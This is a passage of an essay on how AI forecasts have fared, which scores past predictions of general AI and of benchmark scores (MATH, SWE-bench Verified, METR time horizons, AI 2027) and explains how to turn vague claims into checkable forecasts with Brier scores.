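Developers can also aim their training at a test. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. This is consistent with training on similar games but doesn't prove that Anthropic did any. Human help can also raise a model's score on a familiar game without preparing it for unfamiliar ones. The Decoder reported at the launch that, in a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent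 on a known game with a hand-built harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

Astra's performance elsewhere was uneven too. Live Science reports that it scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a broad index of tests from the research company Artificial Analysis, and fell behind Sol on workplace tasks. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index put Astra clearly first. Sceptics who cite only the first index, or optimists who cite only the second, are choosing their evidence after seeing the results.

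The objection that a test is a poor measure is much stronger if the sceptic raised it before a machine passed. For example, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, says the organisation made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove general AI. The test's games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, unlike in most of life. A sceptic who called a test decisive and found fault with it only after a machine passed would give no one a reason to trust the next test.

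A sceptic can also respond to a passed test by revising their forecast. After Astra, Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and moved his date for general AI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine. This is better than simply naming another gap, because it treats the closing of the first gap as evidence.

How long Chollet's tests last is also evidence. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3 solved most of it. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, lasted at most sixteen months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50 to 62.7 percent in less than six. Chollet's own criterion for general AI is coming closer if tasks that ordinary players find easy and machines find hard keep getting harder to invent, and machines master them sooner each time. That would still not settle his claim that general AI needed a new idea, unless he had said which training methods count as new.

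## How forecasts of general AI and of specific capabilities have fared

Few people who forecast AI report their own errors as plainly as Chollet did after Astra's results, so others have collected old predictions and compared them with what happened.

### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, people need resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance that decide whether it came true. On the forecasting website Metaculus, for example, people forecast when the first general AI system will appear. To count, a system must be able to do several things, including pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and assemble a model car from written instructions. Everyone who answers the question knows what they are forecasting, even though some people would define general AI differently.

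If the forecast is a probability *p*, the usual measure is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave 10 percent to an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. One who gave it 60 percent scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which is better because lower scores are better. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50 percent to every question, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that has done worse than someone who knew nothing.

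Squaring the errors discourages exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 60 percent chance. If she reports 60 percent, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she claims to be certain the event will happen, her expected score is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, which is worse.

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Checking this takes many forecasts, and calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.21. Someone who forecasts a 90 percent chance on each rainy day and 10 percent on each dry day scores 0.01.

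### What the founders predicted

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop called for ten men to spend two months working out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The organisers thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if the right scientists worked together for a summer.

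Armstrong and colleagues made this proposal the first of their case studies in 2014 because it ought to have been reliable. It came from Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory; Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer; and John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who had both worked on the mathematics of thought. They divided the problem into parts and recognized several of the difficulties. Computers were already doing calculations that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody had reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that predictions this plausible have rarely been so wrong.

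That verdict is a little harsh, given the forecast's wording. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to the workshop a program that proved theorems in logic, and a generous judge could call it a significant advance on one of the problems, even though they had begun it earlier. The forecast had no resolution criteria, so nobody can settle whether the program counts. The organisers were certainly wrong to expect that the main difficulties would soon be overcome.

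Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original sources of many early predictions to read them in context. The clearest of them have long since passed their dates:

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion after 40 years |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | By 1980, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | Not by 1980 |
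| Marvin Minsky | 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Not by his death in 2016, though he only said "may" |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | A machine will set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978 | Not by 1978 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | Within a generation, "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | Not by the end of the century |
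| I. J. Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine will exist in about 1994, give or take ten years | Not by 2004 |

Simon's 1960 forecast is less extreme in context, because he went on to say that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant general AI. But Simon was talking about comparative advantage, the economic principle that people should do the work at which they are least bad compared with machines. By that principle, people would still have such jobs even if machines could do every job better. The passage is therefore better evidence of what Simon expected people to do in 1980 than of what he expected machines to be able to do.

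The best-known prediction of general AI, which *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970, is probably not genuine. It said that a machine with the "general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Minsky immediately denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter also described a robot doing things its builders had never shown him, and he called Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation is too doubtful to include in a track record of AI forecasts.

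In 1977 McCarthy said that general AI would need "conceptual breakthroughs" and would take between five and 500 years. Nobody had built it by 1982, so his forecast can't fail before 2477. He protected himself from being wrong by giving a range so wide that it gives very little information about when general AI will arrive.

Famous predictions also give a poor idea of what most researchers thought. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent said later. The majority, who expected it by 2022, were too optimistic, but the largest single group, who expected it later, have been right so far.

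### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the early optimists in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He described a pattern in which researchers have an early success, make grand claims, run into unexpected difficulties and end up disappointed. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way.

Dreyfus later called the underlying mistake the first-step fallacy, an idea he credited to Bar-Hillel, the critic of machine translation. The fallacy is to assume that a first success lies on a continuous path to the final goal, so that every later improvement counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey has got closer to the moon, but it can't get much further by climbing, and measuring how fast it climbs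 won't reveal that limit.

This ground alone was not enough to dismiss the founders' early successes, since some first steps do lead to the goal. The Wright brothers' first flight, for example, covered only 120 feet. Dreyfus therefore needed reasons for thinking that AI was more like the monkey, and he gave several. He pointed out that words are ambiguous and that people use context to tell which meaning is intended. He also argued that people recognise objects by unconscious processes that the programs of the time did not imitate. Armstrong and colleagues call these points astoundingly prescient and credit him with being right for the right reasons.

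He also overstated his case, writing that "the boundary may be near" and that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, at least with digital computers. Two years later a chess program at MIT beat him. Digital computers went on to beat the best human players, translate most texts and write fluent prose, and researchers found ways around several of the obstacles he had described.

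Armstrong and colleagues argue that a sensible reader in 1965 would have trusted the Dartmouth group, who had built computers, over a philosopher with no technical training, and would have been wrong. But most outsiders who contradict experts are wrong, and people still read Dreyfus partly because he wasn't. The two cases were chosen for their fame, so they can't establish how often outsiders do better than experts. In these cases, though, the forecasters' credentials gave readers little indication of how well the forecasts would turn out.

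### Ninety-five dates for general AI

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) draws on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the middle, and if someone gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he took that year.

Armstrong and Sotala compared expert and non-expert predictions of when general AI would arrive. The dates varied widely, with gaps of fifty years between experts. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. It was also the most common range among the fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were no different from the non-experts'.

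They also tested the suspicion that forecasters expect general AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data gave the idea little support.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, explains that the column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one option, and not whether the person was an expert. The comparison therefore counted an expert who gave detailed reasons as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but their 2014 paper had already repeated the finding.

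Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what the forecasters actually did:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts are no longer similar. Among the researchers, those working on general AI expected it soonest, perhaps because people who thought it was far off chose other work.

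AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes further corrections. Its researchers removed duplicates, survey averages and predictions that weren't about general AI, and added some that were missing, leaving 65. The median date stayed at 2030. They found that people who make public predictions tend to name earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, by roughly a decade in about half the comparisons, as one would expect if people with exciting opinions are more likely to publish them.

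AI Impacts also checked whether general AI always seems equally far away. Predictions made before and after 2000 put it a similar number of years away. But the six made before 1980 all gave times shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, all six would fall below it once in 64 times. The founders do seem to have been more optimistic than later forecasters.

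### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 still has three years left, but people can already check many of his other predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 in detail. Armstrong and colleagues split the description into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. A statement counted as true if it had happened by 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years.

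The volunteers made 531 judgements. They called 27 percent of the statements true and 15 percent weakly true, which gives a success rate of 42 percent. They called 14 percent weakly false and 32 percent false, and couldn't classify 11 percent. In reviews that Kurzweil commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108 (94 percent) and 127 out of 147 (86 percent).

Armstrong and colleagues consider 42 percent impressive because many of the predictions were specific. For example, Kurzweil predicted that spare computing power on the internet would form virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. A forecaster needs some knowledge to be right 42 percent of the time about unlikely things. But Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so it's unclear how much the misses should count against him. Excluding cases the volunteers couldn't decide, about 48 percent of the judgements were favourable. By those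 judgements, if he had given every statement a 90 percent chance, his Brier score would have been about 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50 percent throughout.

Kurzweil marked his own predictions higher than the volunteers did, and this is more worrying than his misses. Forecasters improve by noticing their errors, and one who thinks he was right nine times out of ten will notice few. Armstrong and colleagues therefore trust his extrapolations of computing trends more than his personal judgement. His forecast for 2029 depends on both, and none of his statements about 2009 tested whether he can predict when someone will find the software that general AI still needs.

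### Moving dates

Recent forecasts of general AI usually come from surveys and websites that collect opinions. AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer in 2016 was a 50 percent chance by 2061. The date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and had 2,778 respondents.

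In the same survey, the forecast depended heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, the combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for every *task*. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that can do every task can surely do every occupation. At least one of the forecasts must therefore be badly wrong, though nobody can say which until much later.

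Metaculus forecasters have shifted their dates further. In 2020 they expected the first general AI system to be several decades away. By 2023 their median date was in the early 2030s, and it has stayed near there since. In July 2026 the site listed October 2032 for general AI, based on about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for a weaker kind that doesn't need to handle physical objects.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's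 definition requires a machine to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This demanding standard may explain part of the gap of almost two decades between the panel's forecast and Metaculus's.

Revising a forecast date does not test the original forecast. When researchers moved their date from 2060 to 2047, nothing had happened to show that 2060 was wrong, and they may yet move it back. Repeated moves in one direction do suggest a fault in how people forecast, because someone who expects to name an earlier date next year already has a reason to name it now. The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts every few months, which at least makes any such drift visible. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports timelines "slightly shorter" than before.

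A few forecasts of general AI will soon be scored. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1 percent and experts 9 percent. One person's opinion is an odd test, but the question makes clear who decides the outcome. If Bostrom says yes, the superforecasters' Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83. If he says no, both will score below 0.01. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast with an earlier deadline from Elon Musk, who said that digital superintelligence might arrive in 2025 and would arrive the next year "for sure".

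### Test scores a year or three ahead

Forecasters of specific capabilities usually predict the best score any system will reach by a certain date on a benchmark, a standard test for AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to do this for several benchmarks. The best system then solved about 7 percent of the problems in MATH, which come from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7 percent, and they did not expect a score of about 50 percent until 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, they predicted 57.1 percent and the best system reached 67.5 percent.

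Google published the MATH result in the last days of the forecast period. If it had published a week later, the forecasters would have looked far more accurate, even though they would have misjudged the coming progress just as badly. They did much better on Steinhardt's two other tests, which were recognising actions in videos and classifying images altered to fool the system. Progress on the altered images was slightly slower than they had predicted.

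A larger tournament produced similar errors. Between June and October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI. Participants tried to persuade one another and revised their forecasts. By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the results on AI:

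| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast would have a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, nearly the worst possible. This was not their only surprise, since both groups gave each of the four results less than an even chance, and the superforecasters gave them less than 10 percent on average.

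The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in two other technologies. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be removing 60 times more carbon dioxide from the air than they were. A general correction for optimism or pessimism would therefore have improved one set of forecasts and worsened the other.

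The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Those rules did well because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Metaculus reports that its users' combined forecasts clearly outperformed naive guesses on its own AI questions.

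### The forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress over the next year, and 421 replied. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were:

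| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

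These forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022. The median forecast for OSWorld was 13 points too low, while a forecast of no change would have been 48 points too low. The respondents had some help, because OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model while the survey was open. Those results raised the starting score on FrontierMath from 2 to 24 percent and on SWE-bench Verified from 55 to 71.7 percent. AI Digest didn't update the figures it showed until several weeks after the survey began, so some people forecast from the old numbers.

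Some of the accuracy may also come from who replied, because people who expect rapid progress will look accurate in a year of rapid progress. But respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner. Epoch AI points out that the two groups could agree about next year's scores even if the first group thought the scores meant less.

Respondents' explanations for their forecasts help account for the largest miss. On Cybench, some said the contests were hard but did not consider how fast scores had been rising. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would suggest their systems were good at hacking. On RE-Bench, a few people predicted scores above 1.82, higher than its designers thought possible.

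The same forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the danger its models posed in four areas. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, averaging 0.26, so the median forecasts did no better than answering 50 percent each time. Nobody could score the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

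Although the forecasters were more enthusiastic about AI than almost anyone else, they underestimated its sales. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

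### An expert panel and a set of fifteen problems

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, the best AI system would solve. The median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent of the set from the third quarter of 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute takes this as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

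A system had apparently done in weeks what the experts expected to take five years, but a commenter on the article noted that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had solved one each. Together, those four had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two. Each problem changes the score by almost 7 percentage points, and a forecast of 14 percent means about two solved problems.

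The benchmark also replaces its problems every quarter, and a later set might be harder. The institute says that its question will resolve at 33 percent or more in any case, so the forecast for 2026 is too low under the rules. It is less certain that the experts misjudged the ability itself by as much as the scores suggest. They also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60 percent by 2030.

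One question asked members of the LEAP panel to predict how other members would eventually judge AI's progress, instead of asking for the chance of each outcome. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, misreported the answers at first and was corrected after a reader pointed out the error. A forecast that 23 percent of a panel will choose a description does not mean that the description has a 23 percent chance of being true.

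### Longer and longer tasks

METR uses a different measure, the length of task that a system can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and finds the length at which a system succeeds half the time. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, so that trend implied a little over three hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

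The trend correctly predicted rapid growth, but its one-year forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would have implied a horizon of about 17 hours by February. METR has since revised its method, lowering recent values by up to 20 percent, and other analysts now estimate that horizons double about every four months. Forecasters who extend an exponential trend have to choose which years to fit it to, and here that choice changes a one-year forecast from three hours to about 17.

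METR's measurements have since reached the limit of what its tasks can measure. In May 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and said that longer measurements were unreliable with its existing tasks. It has too few tasks that take people several days, and creating more is slow because skilled people must also complete them. Someone who forecast 40 hours for late 2026 may never learn whether they were right. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project have both based forecasts on this measure.

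### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about three years. The early chapters include numerical forecasts. In early 2026 the project compared these with what had happened in 2025 and concluded that progress on the measurable quantities had been about 65 percent as fast as forecast. At that rate, a development that the story places two years after its start would take about three.

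One of the misses was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had AI systems scoring 85 percent by the middle of 2025. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9 percent. Other enthusiasts overshot by much more. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a prediction of 75 percent by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, but the best score was 37.2 percent.

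*AI 2027* graded its own forecasts, as Kurzweil did his, but reported a less flattering result. The grade covers only the early part of the scenario. AI systems have progressed on coding tests at 65 percent of the forecast pace, but they may or may not go on to automate research, which the later parts of the scenario depend on.

### Comparing the two records

The most useful difference between the two kinds of forecast is how quickly people learn whether they were wrong:

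| | General AI | Specific capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts already resolved | 15 of the 95 that Armstrong and Sotala collected, as of 2012 | All five benchmark forecasts for 2025, and the four AI results above from the 2022 tournament |
| Typical wait | 15 to 25 years | One to three years |
| Direction of error | Too early every time | Usually too low, sometimes too high |
| Usual form | A single year | A score or a probability |

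As long as general AI doesn't exist, any predicted arrival date that has passed was too early, and a forecast of 2060 can't yet have proved too late. The fifteen failures therefore don't show that people are usually too optimistic about general AI. The 1972 survey is better evidence because it also includes sceptics, and a modest majority of its respondents were optimists.

Forecasts of specific capabilities could have been too high or too low, and they mostly underestimated AI. The exceptions came largely from people who already expected very fast progress. Lowering every AI forecast because the founders' forecasts failed would have made most capability forecasts since 2021 less accurate.

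Armstrong and colleagues cite research finding that experts judge well when tasks recur, divide into parts and give quick feedback, and badly when tasks are unique and their results arrive late or never. Benchmark forecasting is closer to the first kind. The forecasters of 2025 knew about the large misses of 2021 and 2022, whereas Minsky waited decades to learn of his. The later survey does not establish that forecasters have learned, because it covered different people and different tests, and its forecasts were for only one year ahead. Some participants in 2022 forecast three years ahead, which is harder.

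Short-term accuracy also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about the risks of the coming century.

### Faults in the tests

A forecast can also miss because the benchmark is flawed. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores on SWE-bench Verified stopped near 81 percent in 2025. It doubted that faulty problems were the cause, since earlier estimates had put their share at 5 to 10 percent. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up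 about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a system that solved everything else would score about 84 percent. The forecast of 88 percent may therefore have been too high for this test without overestimating the ability it was meant to measure.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. A model could then pass a faulty test by remembering the expected answer. Epoch AI had found that 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

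The most accurate forecast for 2025 has a similar weakness. The median respondent predicted that the best system would score 40 percent on FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7 percent. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, released a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42 percent of its problems. Nobody knows what the best system of 2025 would have scored on the corrected problems, so the close match may be partly luck.

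Even a sound benchmark becomes less informative as scores approach its maximum. When the best score is already 90 percent, a forecast can be at most 10 points too low, so forecasters look more accurate. People then replace the benchmark with a harder one, as ARC Prize has done twice, which makes it difficult to collect a long series of comparable forecasts. Incomplete testing is another problem. The RE-Bench result for 2025 came from one model on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks a rival might have scored higher if anyone had tested it.

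That score of 1.13 means that the model did slightly better than the experts who set the baseline. Respondents had predicted the score almost exactly. But the tasks in RE-Bench have a clear goal and quick feedback, while AI researchers work with millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. Epoch AI warns that doing well on the benchmark doesn't imply that a machine could take over the research. A respondent could therefore have forecast the score correctly without knowing when machines would be able to do AI researchers' work.

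## How to turn an appeal to future algorithms into a checkable forecast

People can check benchmark forecasts because forecasters name a test, a score and a date before the results come in. Someone who appeals to future algorithms can do the same. The claim "a future algorithm will let machines learn on the job as people do" describes roughly what Sutton says language models lack, but no observation could refute it as worded.

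Armstrong and colleagues first look for the part of a claim that an observation could contradict, even if the claim's author meant to predict nothing. Searle, for instance, thought a machine could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything, so his Chinese room argument implies no limit on what machines will do. But he also believed that brains understand and formal programs don't. If a machine that understands can more easily behave as though it does, a team using brain-like parts should build a machine that passes the Turing test before an equally good team using ordinary computers does. People could check this prediction, even though Searle might have disowned it.

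The rewritten claim has to be fair to the original. Armstrong and colleagues warn against the debating trick of interpreting an opponent's claim too broadly and one's own too narrowly. For example, an opponent could take "learn on the job" to mean learning every job, while a defender could say that a program that saves a user's preferences already does it.

Trying to turn a claim into a checkable forecast sometimes shows that the claim has little content. One argument against general AI starts from a proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Even so, a program could outperform people in every situation that people will ever meet.

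### Rewriting the sentence

The advocate starts by naming an ability that people have and current systems lack. A new bookkeeper makes mistakes, gets corrected, and after a month seldom repeats them. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it needs notes or another reminder. The advocate could therefore define the missing ability as "keeping corrections for weeks and applying them to new cases". This definition gives the two sides something definite to disagree about, but it omits other things people learn at work, such as whom to trust and when to bend a rule.

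The forecast then needs a test and a threshold for passing it. Suppose a testing organisation invents twenty small firms, each with two hundred house rules for handling invoices, and writes the rules after the system's training has ended. The system and ten human newcomers work in each firm for twenty days. A supervisor corrects everyone's mistakes for the first ten days and then stops. On the last day, the system and the newcomers each process a hundred new invoices. The system passes in a firm if it makes no more mistakes than the median newcomer, and it passes the whole test if it passes in at least fifteen firms. The organisers should try the test on present systems first, because if one of them passes, the test doesn't require a future algorithm.

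They also have to fix the conditions. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much results can depend on the harness. OpenAI explains that ARC Prize preferred a simple harness because it exposes a model's weaknesses and makes comparisons fairer, whereas companies adapt theirs to each model. In the invoice test, the main condition to settle is whether the system may keep notes. Human newcomers do, so the organisers could allow ten pages for people and machines alike. With these details settled, even opponents could agree on the result. But the test narrows "as people do" to one kind of office work, and a machine that masters invoices might be very bad at nursing.

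A deadline, say the end of 2030, makes the forecast refutable. The drawback is that if the algorithm were found in 2031, the forecast would be false even though the original claim, which had no deadline, would be true. The advocate should also say what happens if nobody runs the test, and whether unreleased systems count. Live Science reports that safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. A forecast limited to public systems could fail because of a decision like that, whatever the algorithms could do, so the forecast should count any system that independent testers can use.

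The advocate then has to say what counts as a new algorithm. This could be a learning or memory procedure that nobody had published before 2027. To show that the procedure mattered, testers would replace it with the best older one, keep the training data and computation the same, and check whether the system then fails. Without this test, a company could credit its success to a trivial new procedure. This part of the forecast is the hardest to check, because it needs the company's cooperation and because a method that a company already uses in secret would count as new. But if the forecast left this part out, the advocate could credit any success to future algorithms, including one that came from more data.

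Now the advocate can give probabilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that some system will pass by the deadline, and a 50 percent chance that, if one does, it will have needed a new algorithm. The probability of both is

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

That leaves a 30 percent chance that a system passes with known methods and a 40 percent chance that none passes. The appeal to future algorithms would be wrong in either case, although an enthusiast for general AI would welcome the first. The original sentence said "will", and some people who would readily assert it may not want to defend a 30 percent chance that a system passes with new algorithms.

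Finally, the advocate lists results that should appear earlier if she is right. For example, some system should pass in at least five of the twenty firms by the end of 2028. Removing its new procedure should hurt performance more the longer the system has been working, because the benefits of learning build up. If neither happens, she should lower her 60 percent estimate without waiting for 2030. An advocate who expects one sudden insight could reasonably refuse to list early results, but others would then have little reason to trust her forecast before the deadline.

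The sentence now gives a 60 percent chance that a system will match the median newcomer in fifteen of twenty imaginary firms by the end of 2030, and a 30 percent chance that it will need a learning or memory procedure not published before 2027. These forecasts don't test the broader belief that some algorithm will someday let machines learn everything people learn at work.

### Hidden assumptions and other histories

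Two experts can argue for years without addressing the source of their disagreement because each takes something different for granted. For example, Armstrong and colleagues find that Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem relies on the assumption that a real computer program is more like an ideal reasoner, who sees every consequence of its rules at once, than like a person. People who disagree about Lucas's argument could debate that assumption instead of Gödel's theorem.

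The sentence about learning on the job assumes that what is missing is an algorithm. It might instead be data, since few firms record how new workers improve, or permission, if companies don't want a system to keep changing after they have checked that it is safe. These possibilities lead to different forecasts. If data is the obstacle, a 2026 method trained on the records of ten thousand newcomers should pass the invoice test. Stating such assumptions usually makes a prediction weaker but more likely to be true, because it no longer covers futures in which they are false.

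Armstrong and colleagues tested Hanson's model by imagining a slightly different history, a method they called a "counterfactual resiliency check". They also applied the check to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which covers the evolution of life as well as technology. A meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and a second, worse Black Death could have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. Anyone who accepts the law must explain why such accidents would have made no difference.

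Suppose our advocate chose 2030 because major ideas seem to arrive about every six years, with AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. If the transformer's inventors had taken other jobs, it might have appeared in 2020 and reasoning models in 2027. The average interval would then be seven and a half years, and the same method would give 2034. A law of progress shouldn't depend that much on a few career decisions. Imagining such accidents is a rough check, since nobody can rerun history and people will choose the accidents that suit them, but it shows how few events some patterns depend on. A forecast based on how quickly scores on the invoice test were rising would have a better foundation.

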